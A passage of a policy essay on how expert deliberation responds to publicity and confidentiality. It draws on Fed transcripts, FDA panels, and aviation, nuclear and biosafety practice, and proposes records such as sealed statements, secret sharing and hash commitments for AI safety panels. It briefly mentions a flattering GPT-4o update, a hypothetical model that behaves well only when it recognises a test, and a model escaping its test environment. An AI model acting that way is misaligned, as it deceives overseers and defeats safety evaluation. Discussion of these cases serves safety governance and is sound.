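| Measure | All members, economic discussion | All members, policy discussion | Newcomers, economic discussion | Newcomers, policy discussion |
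|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | Unclear | +30% | Unclear | Unclear |
| Statements | Unclear | −16% | Unclear | −34% |
| Questions | Unclear | −29% | Unclear | −52% |
| Numbers quoted | +53% | +45% | +48% | +78% |
| Predicted agreement with Greenspan | Not measured | Unclear | Not measured | +3.5% |

In the policy discussion, members made longer contributions, interrupted less and asked fewer questions. Newcomers withdrew from it the most, covered a narrower range of topics and were somewhat more likely to sound as if they agreed with the chairman. In the economic discussion, though, newcomers brought in more data than veterans did and moved away from the topics their colleagues were covering. Hansen and colleagues interpret this as evidence that newcomers both prepared more beforehand (the discipline effect) and took fewer risks once Greenspan had stated his view (the conformity effect).

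Some of the evidence for conformity is modest. Predicted agreement rose by only 3.5 percent, and the difference between newcomers and veterans was no longer significant when Hansen and colleagues replaced their prediction with Meade's coding of who dissented. The drop in questions is much larger and probably matters more.

The evidence for discipline also has a weakness. As a check, Hansen and colleagues repeated their analysis as if the change had happened in October 1990. Newcomers' use of numbers in the economic discussion appeared to rise by 47.5 percent, almost exactly as much as after the real change. This false effect was too imprecise to be statistically significant, and they attributed it to noise. Their other measure, the share of speech on data-heavy topics, is more convincing because it rose by 24 percent among newcomers after the real change and fell in the false test.

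More numbers don't always mean more thought, either. Every member of the committee has expert staff, who can fill a speech with statistics.

### Did newcomers become more useful?

Discipline should make a newcomer's remarks more informative, and conformity should make them less so. To see which effect was larger, Hansen and colleagues measured influence with a method similar to the one Google first used to rank web pages. A newcomer counts as influential if, for example, she talks about productivity in the economic discussion and her colleagues then take it up in the policy discussion. She counts as more influential if those colleagues are influential themselves. Hansen and colleagues also measured whether the topics she raised in one meeting's policy discussion came up in the next meeting's.

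Newcomers gained influence relative to veterans on both measures. Their influence on the committee rose by about 2 to 7 percent within a meeting and 1 to 6 percent from one meeting to the next, depending on how the researchers measured similarity between speeches. Their influence on Greenspan at the following meeting rose by about 2 to 12 percent. If newcomers had mostly been hiding what they thought, their colleagues should have had less reason to pick up their subjects. Hansen and colleagues therefore conclude that discipline was at least as strong as conformity, though they do not claim that American monetary policy improved.

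The results from one meeting to the next may have another explanation. The committee returns to many of the same subjects each time, so the speeches of a member who sticks to those subjects will resemble her colleagues' next speeches even if they learned nothing from her. Newcomers did cover fewer subjects in the policy discussion, and this alone could have raised their score. This problem affects the results within a meeting less, because they start from the economic discussion, where newcomers had become less like everyone else. But those results are also smaller for Greenspan, and only weakly significant on one of the three measures of similarity. The conclusion that discipline had the larger effect is therefore plausible, but it rests on fairly small changes in who echoed whom.

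### Other readings of the same transcripts

Gardner and Woolley (2017), in *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations*, studied Fed meetings under several chairmen from 1978 to 2007 and found that leadership affected deliberation more than transparency did. They counted words people use to give reasons or draw conclusions, and found that publication had no separate effect on how often members used them. Members reasoned more when they participated more equally and when they disagreed more often.

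This doesn't contradict the finding that meetings became more scripted. A member can read out a statement full of reasons without responding to anything her colleagues have said, and counting those terms would not show whether she had responded. The long period also helps separate the effect of publicity from Greenspan's own influence, which a study of his years alone cannot easily do.

A newer study is more favourable to publicity. In *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026) analysed 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. They agree that spoken disagreement fell after 1993, especially among governors, but estimate that publicity made members' recommendations more accurate on average over the whole period. In their model, members who leaned towards high or low interest rates held back their bias to look like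 impartial experts, which improved accuracy and explains part of the fall in dissent.

The gain was uneven, with recommendations becoming more accurate in recessions but less accurate in booms, so someone worried mainly about inflation might have preferred secrecy. Publicity also made regional presidents respond more to unemployment in their own districts, which made their advice on national policy worse. An outside adviser on an AI panel could react the same way if her professional colleagues would read the minutes.

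"Accurate" has a special meaning here, however. Iaryczower and colleagues inferred the right answer from economic forecasts and the pattern of members' recommendations, rather than checking each recommendation against what later happened to the economy. Their model assumes that some members are experts who always know the right answer. It leaves out extra preparation, so it cannot confirm that discipline outweighed conformity, but it gives a separate reason to think that publicity might have helped.

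### How FDA panels vote

The FDA asks committees of outside experts to advise it by voting on questions such as whether a new drug is safe and effective, then makes the decision itself. Members used to vote in turn, so the last to vote had already heard everyone else. The FDA changed what members could see of each other's votes, but the public could see the votes both before and after the change.

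*Herd Behavior in FDA Committees* (Newham and Midjord) reports that the FDA worried about herding and momentum in committee votes. In 2007 the agency moved to simultaneous voting. *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) notes that votes stayed open under the new procedure. Members could still expect the public to know how they had voted, but they could no longer wait to see their colleagues' votes before casting their own. Pink Sheet's *Stand Up and Be Counted* reported that members of a heart drug panel in December 2007 found electronic voting devices beside their microphones, but that not every committee seemed to have heard about the new procedure.

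Newham and Midjord used more than ten thousand votes from before and after the change to estimate how much herding there had been. Panel members often agree because the evidence is clear, so agreement alone does not prove herding. But if members copied each other, their votes should depend on earlier votes when they vote in turn, and this dependence should disappear when they vote simultaneously.

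Newham and Midjord estimate that about half of the experts were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes went the other way. Only about 9 percent of the votes cast in turn were herd votes, or about one vote on a panel of 12, because usually an expert's own view agreed with the earlier votes or those votes were too mixed to sway her. This herding is far milder than in the theoretical example of a ten-person panel where everyone copies the first reviewer, but one vote can still decide a close question.

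Temporary members, whom the FDA brings in for a particular meeting, were more likely than regular members to follow others. In one version of the model, 55 percent of temporary members and 38 percent of regular members were willing to do so. A safety panel that invites a specialist for her independent view of a single AI system might therefore get less independence than it hoped.

Newham and Midjord conclude that simultaneous voting combines the experts' information better, but it does not make their judgements independent, because they discuss the drug before voting. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?* found that when a heart-device panel split its vote in meetings between 1997 and 2005, members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority. This held whether the panel voted in turn or all at once.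 Early speakers may have won over enough colleagues to form a majority before the last speakers had their say. A company that wanted its reviewers' independent opinions would have to collect them before the discussion.

### From central bankers to AI safety advisers

The Federal Reserve's committee resembles a safety panel more than its formal voting rules suggest. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025), the chairman's preferred policy has passed almost one for one into the final decision, while other members' preferences have had only a weak effect. In practice, the other members have advised the chairman much as safety staff advise a chief executive. Still, Meyer recalled that ideas raised at one meeting often shaped the decision at the next.

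Members changed their behaviour even though they knew that nobody outside would read their words for five years, by which time the economic results would be in. Newcomers still asked about half as many questions relative to veterans. Five years is also a long time in AI. If OpenAI had sealed its testers' doubts about the flattering GPT-4o update for that long, the public would not have read them until 2030, four years after the company retired the model.

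People can still learn from records that are disclosed late. Gardner and Woolley (2016), in *Measuring Deliberative Conditions*, point out that before the 2008 financial crisis, outsiders could not have known that the committee scarcely mentioned credit default swaps, contracts that insure against a borrower's default and played a large part in the crisis. A summary of the members' discussion would not necessarily have revealed this. With a full transcript, a later reader can search for what the members missed, as OpenAI missed sycophancy in its launch tests.

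The effect of naming advisers is harder to infer from the Federal Reserve case, because the Fed moved from summaries to near-verbatim text, attached names to remarks and promised to publish the text, all at the same time. Members might have kept asking questions if the transcripts had left out their names, or if only a few authorised people could read them. The FDA's experts voted publicly under both procedures, so that case doesn't show the effect of naming them either. A company choosing between signed and unsigned internal minutes can learn little from these cases about which would work better.

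These committees are more informative about which part of a review to record in detail. Publicity seemed to help most when members presented evidence they had prepared, and to do the most harm when they had to react to each other. Hansen and colleagues describe how the Bank of England divides its rate-setting meetings along these lines. Members argue freely on the first day and read out prepared statements of their positions on the second, and the bank publishes transcripts of only the second day, after eight years. For a safety panel, the equivalent of the first day may be more valuable. The most useful contribution to the GPT-4o review might have been a naive question about whether anyone had tested for flattery, and newcomers at the Federal Reserve became much less likely to ask questions once they knew the public would read them.

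Safety staff and executives at an AI company could also easily talk privately before an official meeting, since they share offices and message each other all day, much as the governors shared a building. Outside advisers, such as OpenAI's well-being council, are more like the regional presidents, who arrived for the formal meeting after the governors had already talked. If a company began to transcribe its safety meetings, these advisers might find that staff and executives had held the main debate before they arrived.

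Members of the Federal Reserve's committee also have more protection than most safety advisers. Governors serve terms of up to 14 years and regional presidents serve renewable five-year terms, while members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group serve one-year terms. Still, Lawrence Roos, a former regional president, thought that a young colleague with a career to build and a family to support would oppose the governors more gently.

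The largest difference is how often people find out who was right. The committee makes eight decisions a year, and new inflation and unemployment figures keep coming out, so observers can slowly form an opinion of each member. Drug panels get some feedback too, since doctors may discover side effects after a drug goes on sale. Warnings about an AI catastrophe may never be tested this way, so observers may never form a firm opinion of an expert as they do of a veteran central banker. She could behave like a newcomer throughout her career, because she would still have reasons both to prepare well and to avoid standing out.

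## Confidential safety review in medicine, aviation, nuclear power and biosafety

Other safety fields have spent decades working out who should see sensitive discussions, and when. Medicine and aviation keep some very detailed records but restrict who can read them. Nuclear power and biosafety have moved towards publishing what their experts say.

### Committees that monitor drug trials

When a company tests a new drug, a group of outside experts called a data monitoring committee often reviews the results while the trial is still running and advises the company to continue, change or stop the trial. Apart from the statisticians who prepare the figures, the committee's members are often the only people who know whether patients on the new drug are doing better than the other participants.

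FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guide for sponsors, describes how the committees should meet. In an open session, company representatives, trial doctors and sometimes FDA staff can join the committee to discuss topics such as recruitment and dropout rates. The committee then compares the treatments in a closed session, which only its members and the statistician attend. It keeps separate minutes of each session. Afterwards it sends the sponsor a written report, which can be a single sentence recommending that the trial continue. If the committee recommends a change, it should explain why, revealing only as much confidential data as the sponsor needs to decide.

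The sponsor makes the final decision, as an AI executive does after a safety review. But the closed minutes stay with the committee or the group that prepares its confidential reports, not with the sponsor, and FDA may ask for them after the trial ends. FDA also recommends that sponsors tell it about all of the committee's safety recommendations, even when the side effects don't count as serious. A sponsor that overrules its committee therefore has to expect FDA to find out.

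FDA's reason for the secrecy is to prevent bias, since a company that knew its drug was doing badly might alter the trial to improve the result. This reason mostly disappears when the trial ends, which makes it easy to choose a date for opening the minutes to the regulator. Trial committees are good evidence that experts can work confidentially and still keep proper minutes. Because the secrecy has little to do with candour, however, they are weak evidence that confidentiality makes experts franker.

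Monitoring boards can also correct a company that misreports results. On 22 March 2021 AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had been 79 percent effective in a large American trial. The trial's monitoring board had seen newer data that pointed to between 69 and 74 percent, and it complained to the company and to US health agencies. One of those agencies made the dispute public within a day, and AstraZeneca soon published a figure of 76 percent. The board could correct the company because it had the data and a public body to write to.

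In late 1999 the safety board for a trial of the painkiller Vioxx noticed more deaths and heart problems in one group of patients than in the other. The board called the trends "disconcerting" in its minutes, but the numbers were small and the trial was nearly over, so the board let it continue. Merck, which made the drug, withdrew it in 2004 because of the risk to the heart, and the minutes came out in the lawsuits that followed. The board's decision may have been defensible, but without the minutes nobody could have shown that it had seen the pattern. The chairman's family owned about $70,000 of Merck shares, and he took a consulting contract with the company at around the time the trial ended. FDA's draft guide recommends that members of such boards have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor beyond their pay for serving.

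### Hospital reports that courts cannot demand

Hospitals have much stronger protection against disclosure. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 lets a hospital send staff reports of mistakes and near misses to a patient safety organisation, a federally approved outside body. The organisation looks for patterns across many hospitals and sends back advice. The reports, the analysis and the staff's deliberations become "patient safety work product", which injured patients' lawyers and journalists using public-records laws generally cannot obtain. The main exceptions include some criminal cases, after a judge has read the material in private.

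The Act does not protect the patient's ordinary medical records, so a family can still find out what treatment the patient received, but they will have much more difficulty learning what the hospital's own experts thought had gone wrong. The protection also has no end date.

The health department's inspector general surveyed hospitals about the scheme in 2019. About 59 percent of general hospitals in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, worked with a patient safety organisation. Of these hospitals, 97 percent found the organisation valuable, and 80 percent said its feedback had helped prevent harm. These are the opinions of hospitals that chose to take part, so they can't show how many patients the law saved.

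An earlier study by the same inspector general suggests that fear is only part of the problem. It looked at Medicare patients who were harmed in hospital in October 2008, just before the new scheme began operating. Staff had reported only 14 percent of the events to their hospital's own system. They had not considered 62 percent of all the events reportable, and another 25 percent were of a kind they usually reported but had not this time. Legal protection might help with some of that 25 percent, but it can do little when staff do not recognise a problem.

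A privilege this strong gives hospitals a reason to claim it for ordinary records. In 2016 the health department issued guidance that a hospital cannot make a record privileged if another law requires the hospital to keep it. The Florida Supreme Court reached a similar result in 2017, when it let a family suing a hospital obtain incident reports that Florida law required. This limit matters for AI companies too, because a company with such a privilege could try to keep its test results confidential by routing them through the protected channel.

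### Aviation's incident reports and cockpit recordings

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early while approaching Washington's Dulles airport and hit a hill, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a national reporting scheme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports instead. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA an account with a name attached, and an analyst may call back with questions. NASA then removes the name, returns it to the sender, and puts the anonymous account in a public database. It alerts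 the FAA and others to urgent hazards.

When someone reports a safety problem to NASA, the FAA agrees not to use the report against them, except in cases of accidents or crimes. It also usually waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days. NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never exposed a reporter's identity.

The large number of reports doesn't show how much confidentiality encourages reporting, because pilots also report to get the waiver, which can save their licence. NASA also warns that the number of reports about a hazard doesn't show how common it is, since people choose what to send in.

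Cockpit voice recorders work differently because the crew can't choose what is recorded. After an accident, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) takes custody of the recording, and a small group of investigators and technical experts listens to it and prepares a transcript. Federal law forbids the board to release the audio. The board must publish the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant, either at its public hearing or, if it holds none, when it publishes most of the other factual reports. A court can order access to more only if it finds that a fair trial requires it. The FAA may not use the recording to fine a pilot or suspend a licence.

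The arrangement for cockpit voice recordings is probably the most carefully designed of these, but it failed to preserve evidence in January 2024, when a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. The recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and it recorded over the emergency before anyone saved the recording. Later that year, Congress required 25-hour recorders and gave airlines up to six years to install them. An AI company that automatically deletes chat messages after a few weeks could lose evidence in the same way.

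### Reporting a fact and giving a judgement

Confidential reporting in aviation is quite different from off-the-record expert advice, although people sometimes cite its success as a reason to allow such advice. A pilot who flew at the wrong altitude fears punishment for his own mistake, and a waiver of penalties removes most of that fear. An adviser who thinks an AI model is unsafe has usually done nothing wrong. She may fear contradicting her boss or turning out to be mistaken, and a waiver would not help with either.

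Factual reports also keep most of their value when they are anonymous. If fifty anonymous pilots say that a chart confused them, someone can check the chart. But if an anonymous reviewer estimates a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, an executive will want to know what she tested and how accurate her earlier forecasts were. A pilot's report is also not advice on a pending decision, so an airline has little opportunity to claim that the pilot supported its decision.

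After forty years of trusted incident reporting in aviation, some experts whose job was to judge safety still worried about reporting undue pressure. Boeing employs engineers who check its aircraft designs on the FAA's behalf. In a company survey in 2016, while Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, 39 percent of respondents perceived possible undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. A congressional committee published the figures in 2020, after two 737 MAX crashes.

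The hospital law protects experts' deliberations as well as reports of mistakes. The inspector general's figures measure hospitals' participation, their satisfaction and the reporting of events, but not whether the law made surgeons franker when reviewing a colleague's operation.

The NTSB publishes its accident reports, including its view of the probable cause, but Congress has barred anyone from using them as evidence in a civil suit for damages. The investigators' factual reports are admissible. Unlike confidentiality, this protection lets everyone read and criticise the experts' judgement. It blocks only the use that might have made them more cautious in writing it.

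An engineer at an AI company whose mistake let a model out of its test environment would be in much the same position as the pilot, and a waiver might well persuade him to report it promptly. But the testers who thought the GPT-4o update felt slightly off were giving a judgement. People like them are better compared with nuclear experts, who have to put their disagreements in writing.

### Reactor advisers before and after publicity

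Reactor safety advisers in the United States at first worked in private, later had their conclusions published, and eventually did most of their work in public. In June 1956 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards warned the Atomic Energy Commission by letter that it lacked enough information to be sure a planned reactor near Detroit, Fermi 1, could run there without danger to the public. The commission withheld the letter and approved construction. Congress learned of this and responded in 1957 by establishing the committee in law and requiring that its reports on individual reactors be published.

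The discussions behind the reports stayed private. In August 1966, after Congress passed the Freedom of Information Act, the committee's chairman, David Okrent, wrote to the commission in alarm. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *PL-89-487, Amending Section 3 of the Administrative Procedure Act* (1966) explains that the committee treated its minutes, drafts, agendas and consultants' reports as non-public. Okrent argued that the possibility of disclosure would inhibit discussion and "hurt rather than help the cause of public safety". Two months later, Fermi 1 partly melted down, injuring no one. A loose metal plate had blocked the coolant, so the accident doesn't settle whether the committee had the right doubts in 1956.

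The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 opened the meetings of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the public. The committee now advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. It publishes its transcripts online. According to its *Bylaws* (2026), members prepare their letters to the commission in public unless an exemption applies, such as one for secret information. A member who disagrees with a letter should first try to persuade the others. If that fails, she can append her own comments, and colleagues can endorse them by name. If the committee decides not to take up a safety concern, a member may write to the commission personally.

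These rules allow more visible dissent than any that OpenAI or Anthropic has published for its own staff. They also let NRC staff or the company seeking a licence check a draft for secrets and factual errors, but not comment on its substance.

Nobody seems to have counted the committee's dissents before and after it opened its meetings to the public, as researchers did at the Federal Reserve, so Okrent's prediction remains untested. Richard Meserve, a former NRC chairman whom the American Nuclear Society quotes in a history of the committee, considered candour one of the committee's enduring characteristics. He traced it to the committee's predecessor, which Edward Teller chaired from 1947, so on his account it began in private and survived the move to public meetings. But he was describing a reputation, and he could not know what members had held back.

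Members and subcommittees can also meet NRC staff in closed session to gather information, including on matters the staff have not yet decided. Under the bylaws, only the full committee can adopt a position, which reduces the risk that its decisions are in effect made in these sessions. Still, a member could make up her mind in the closed session and only announce her conclusion in the open one.

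Decision makers who have to publish a committee's advice can still ask for less of it, as happened with the reactor safeguards committee. According to the NRC's web page *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, an executive order of May 2025 cut the committee's functions to the minimum the law allows. The committee now concentrates on new reactors and proposed safety standards, and looks at other hazards only if the commission asks.

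### How nuclear staff put dissent on file

NRC employees have two procedures for disagreeing. They can refuse to agree to a draft document and file a "non-concurrence". If the agency has already taken a position, they can file a "differing professional opinion", which an NRC directive (2023) explains in detail.

A panel of experts who had no part in the original decision first agrees with the employee on a short statement of her concerns, so that nobody can later answer a weaker version of them. The panel then investigates and writes a report. A senior manager, who does not have to follow the report, gives a written decision detailed enough for an independent reader to understand the reasons. The employee can appeal to the agency's top official or, for some offices, to the commission itself.

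An employee who wants to stay anonymous can ask a manager to file for her, and only that manager will know who she is. When the case closes, the agency puts her submission, the panel's report and the decision in one file and keeps it for 30 years. It asks whether she wants managers to consider publishing the file, and she can ask them to remove her name from the public version. Managers make the final decision. The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) includes an internal study of reprisal that shows why some employees might want anonymity.

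The agency had surveyed people who filed non-concurrences. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) reported the results:

| What those who had objected reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Poor performance reviews afterwards | 75% |
| Exclusion from work activities | 63% |
| Losing out on a promotion | 25% |
| Verbal abuse by supervisors or colleagues | 25% |
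| Full consideration of their views before the decision | 32% |

These numbers are alarming, but they come from a small group and record what people believed had happened to them. The inspector general found several cases in which an employee's rating fell right after a non-concurrence but, according to the internal study, could not establish that the objection had caused the fall. The agency's spokesman pointed to a division head who had objected to a staff paper and kept his job, but he was a senior manager, and his example might not reassure a junior engineer much.

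When the agency released the internal study in 2018, it blacked out the dissenters' answers. Few people had filed objections, and some of their names were already public, so even a percentage might have identified someone. An AI company with only a handful of safety reviewers would have the same problem.

Surveys of the whole NRC workforce give a better idea of how the rest felt. In 1998 only 45 percent of employees believed it was safe to speak up. By 2015, 77 percent did, with most of the improvement coming by 2009. In 2015 about 62 percent said they would be willing to use one of the two formal procedures. About 15 percent said they would not, most of them (roughly one employee in eight) because they feared the consequences. About a third thought that filing harmed a career.

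The procedure therefore seems to record dissent well once someone files it, but to give that person rather poor protection. People rarely use it. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), each year the agency makes thousands of decisions and handles about ten formal disagreements or fewer. The low number could mean that colleagues settle most disputes informally, as the agency hopes, or that many people who disagree stay quiet.

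In March 2026 the agency cut its target for handling a differing professional opinion from 135 business days to between 11 and 21. Non-concurrences had been taking 59 business days, and their target is now between 11 and 15. Staff now rank each objection by its importance to safety and check whether the agency has already dealt with it. Mike King, the agency's top official, said that many objections had not mattered much for safety and that nobody wanted to spend years on them. His complaint is fair, and a dissent procedure that takes half a year would be useless to an AI company that releases a model every few weeks. But staff rank objections before the full review, so an objection to how the agency measures importance could get the least attention.

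In a 2026 paper proposing fewer reactor inspections, the NRC disclosed that an employee had objected to part of the plan, a change in how inspectors decide which findings are more than minor. The commissioners therefore learned of the disagreement before they voted, and the paper is a record that the staff were not unanimous. The commissioners approved the plan, including the disputed change, on 25 March (*Staff Requirements*, 2026).

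### Biosafety minutes on the web

American institutions that do certain kinds of genetic research must have a biosafety committee to judge whether each project is safe. For meetings since 1 June 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) has required these institutions to post the approved minutes online, after any permitted redactions, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025). NIH also publishes the committee members' names. Baylor College of Medicine's *IBC Meeting Minutes* notes that minutes of older meetings remain available on request, so the new rule mainly makes minutes easier to find.

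A case at Texas A&M University suggests that putting committee minutes online could matter. In 2006 a laboratory worker there caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, and the university failed to report it to the federal government, which the law required it to do. A small watchdog group, the Sunshine Project, uncovered the infection the following year through public-records requests. The government suspended the university's work on the most dangerous pathogens, and the university later paid a $1 million fine. The group found the case because it knew how to request records and kept doing so. More people can check minutes that are online, though the minutes still won't include an infection that nobody mentions to the committee.

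The rule leaves a lot of freedom over what the minutes contain. The NIH (2025) posts its own committee's minutes, which give each member's name and expertise and note that one absent member had sent comments. Minutes posted by Nova Southeastern University (2025) list the committee's questions about a project with a viral vector (a virus used to carry genes into cells), including how much of it the laboratory would produce. The committee approved the project 6 to 0 on condition of changes. For another project, the vote is again 6 to 0 but the space after "Discussion" is blank, so a reader can't tell whether the members had no doubts or nobody wrote them down.

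Institutions also have to interpret the rules on what they may leave out. According to its June 2025 minutes, the committee at the University of Tennessee at Chattanooga (2025) understood that it could hide a project's title only to protect trade or patent secrets, campus security or national security. Anthropic's list of reasons for redacting a Risk Report is broader.

The rule is too new to provide good evidence on whether committee members speak less under it. Unanimous votes prove little, because committees were often unanimous before the rule too. A fair test would compare the questions and conditions recorded in minutes from before and after June 2025, and the older minutes are still available on request.

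### What AI companies lack

The protections in these fields depend on who holds the record, how the law limits its use, what a regulator can see, and when other people can read it. The last row shows the usual position of AI companies.

| Arrangement | Who holds the record | Legal shield | Regulator's access | When others can read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trial committees | The committee or the group preparing its reports | No special one | FDA may ask after the trial | No set date |
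| Hospital safety reports | The hospital and an outside safety organisation | Strong federal privilege | Very limited | Generally never |
| Aviation incident reports | NASA | The FAA cannot use most reports against their authors | Anonymous reports and alerts | After NASA removes names |
| Cockpit recordings | The NTSB | Limits on release and on use in court | The NTSB hears everything | Relevant transcript during the investigation |
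| Reactor advisers | The committee's staff | None for open meetings | Full | Soon after the meeting |
| NRC staff dissent | The NRC | Rules against reprisal | The regulator is the employer | After the case closes, if managers agree |
| Biosafety committees | The institution | None for posted minutes | The same minutes as the public | After the committee approves them |
| AI safety review | The company | Ordinary legal privilege; whistleblower rules | Summaries in California; fuller reports in the EU | No set date |

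The easiest protection for AI companies to add would be an independent custodian of confidential records, because it needs no new law. NASA can promise confidentiality to pilots because neither the airlines nor the FAA can get the pilots' names from NASA. METR has access to Anthropic but does not keep the company's files. No outsider acts as custodian at an AI company, so an adviser who speaks in confidence has to trust the people she is criticising to protect that confidence.

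Companies cannot create a legal shield for themselves beyond ordinary privilege. The aviation example suggests that legislators could bar the use of experts' conclusions in damages suits even when those conclusions are published. California's whistleblower rules for employees resemble the NRC's rules against reprisal, but the NRC's surveys suggest that such rules do not remove the fear of retaliation.

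AI regulators already have some access, especially in the EU, but none routinely expects to ask for closed minutes when the work is done, as FDA does. The AI rules also set no date for opening the records. State rules require companies to keep documents for at least five years and EU rules for at least ten, but after that a company may be free to destroy them without anyone having read them.

A company facing lawsuits will want the legal shield first, but that would be the most dangerous of the four to grant on its own. Hospitals have a strong privilege, but patients keep access to their medical records, and other laws require reports of serious harm. An AI company with the same privilege and no outside custodian, regulator or date for opening the records could keep its experts' warnings from everyone who might have acted on them.

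## Ways to combine confidential discussion with a reviewable record

An AI company could combine private advice with a reviewable record in several ways. An invented case shows what each would achieve and where it would fail.

A company asks seven experts whether to release a new model on schedule, and five say yes. The panel's only virologist wants two more weeks of testing because the model's advice on altering viruses struck her as better than its test scores suggested. One of the three specialists in model testing also wants to wait because he suspects the model behaved well only when it recognised a test. The chief executive hears them all and releases the model on time.

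If nobody kept a record, he could truthfully tell the board that the panel had supported the release, and the board would have no reason to ask about viruses. The meeting could also have gone wrong in other ways. The virologist might have said nothing (silence) or voted with the majority against her own judgement (conformity). The chief executive might have listened politely and given her warning no thought (ignored advice). After an accident, someone might have changed the story of what the panel said (altered history).

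### Vote counts without names

The company could keep unattributed minutes, which record the vote count and the reasons on each side without naming who said what. If the minutes show five votes for release and two for delay, the board learns that the panel was split, and the chief executive can no longer imply otherwise. British advisory bodies already publish unattributed minutes, and American biosafety committees post vote counts.

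The vote count alone protects the dissenters fairly well. A reader who knows only the membership and the result would give each member a two in seven chance of having voted for delay. Once the minutes mention the model's advice on altering viruses, readers know the virologist was one of the two. They can also guess that the doubt about recognising tests came from one of the three testing specialists.

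The secretary could write only that two members wanted more testing of dangerous capabilities. This would conceal the virologist's identity, but the board would not learn what it most needs to know, that the one person qualified to judge the danger was worried about it. A second virologist on the panel would protect her better than careful wording, although readers could still narrow the source of the concern down to two people.

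Vote counts can also reveal some conformity. Suppose members vote in writing before and after their discussion, and the vote moves from 4–3 to 5–2 in favour of release. If the minutes include both counts, a reader can see that somebody probably moved towards release, but not who. Leaving out the names should make members freer to change their minds than the watched voters in Fehrler and Hughes's study were. But the counts don't show whether the member was persuaded by a good argument or gave in to pressure.

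### Signed statements under seal

A company could keep a fuller record by asking members for signed statements and sealing them. All seven members should write one. If only the dissenters did, the number of envelopes and the people delivering them might identify the dissenters, and nobody could later check whether the other five had considered the danger. The chief executive should read the arguments without the signatures before deciding on the release, since a dissent that stays sealed until later cannot affect that decision.

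With the signatures, the virologist can later prove that she gave a warning that turned out to be right, and the company can take it into account if most of her warnings over the years came to nothing. American reactor-safety advisers already sign their dissents, though in public.

If the company's lawyers keep the envelopes, however, they can open them to find out who objected, or never open them. The virologist can foresee both possibilities and may therefore write a milder statement or none at all.

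### An independent custodian and a divided key

The company could instead let an outside custodian hold the statements, much as the monitoring committees in drug trials keep their closed minutes away from the sponsor. Members would send their statements directly to the custodian, so nobody at the company could edit or remove one. But the custodian might depend on the company for its fees, leak the file, or refuse to release it when it was due.

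Splitting an encryption key among several people makes everyone less dependent on a single custodian. Someone encrypts the file, and a program divides the key into shares so that a chosen number of the people holding shares can rebuild the key together. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a standard method in 1979.

The method uses a straight line when there are three holders and any two of them can rebuild the key. The key is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis. Suppose the key is 42 and the line rises by 7 at each step. The holders then receive the heights at steps one, two and three, which are 49, 56 and 63. Two points determine a straight line, so any two holders can draw it and read off 42. One holder alone can't find the key, because a line through her point could cross the axis at any height. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around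 like a clock, so that a single holder's number gives no hint of the key.

In the example, the board, a representative of the panel and an outside auditor could each hold a share. The board could not open the file alone to look for the dissenters, nor could it keep the file closed by refusing to cooperate, because the other two could open it. Any two holders acting together could open the file or keep it closed, so the choice of holders matters a great deal. With five holders and a threshold of three, any three can open the file or keep it closed. Raising the threshold to four makes opening harder, but then two holders can block it.

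Each holder needs a copy of the encrypted file as well as a share of the key, because dividing the key does not protect the file itself. Whoever creates the key could keep a duplicate, which is a good reason not to let the company create it. Over a long delay, holders may lose their shares or close down, and a court may order them to open the file early. Organisations already divide keys to protect other valuable secrets, but no AI company appears to have done so for a safety panel's records.

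### Fingerprinting the minutes

A cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, is a short string of characters computed from a document. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. The company could publish the hash on the evening of the meeting and keep the minutes secret. When the minutes became public years later, anyone could compute their hash and compare it with the published one to check whether the text had changed.

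However, minutes are often predictable, which makes a plain fingerprint unsafe. Seven members who each vote yes or no can vote in only 128 ways. If the minutes follow a standard form, an outsider could write out all 128 versions, compute their fingerprints and see which one matches. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for verifying the responses of AI services, warns that requests with few possible contents can be guessed in the same way.

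The company can prevent this by adding a random value to the minutes before it computes the fingerprint, and keeping that value secret until the file opens. A value of 256 random bits is too long to guess. Cryptographers call the result a commitment. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), a commitment must be "hiding", so that it leaks nothing about the text, and "binding", so that nobody can feasibly open it to a different text. The custodians should also keep copies of the random value, because the company could otherwise make the check impossible by losing it.

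The company might later want to reveal only the virologist's statement. A Merkle tree, which *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) uses for a different purpose, combines the fingerprints of many entries into one. The company could publish only the combined fingerprint and later prove that her statement was among the entries, without revealing the other six. Each entry would need its own random value, or readers might guess a colleague's vote from its fingerprint.

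Anthropic already publishes fingerprints of software flaws that its models have found. Its public ledger listed 7,349 of them on 2 November 2026. Readers see only the fingerprint and a date until Anthropic notifies the program's maintainer. The company adds information as disclosure proceeds, and names the affected project when the disclosure window closes.

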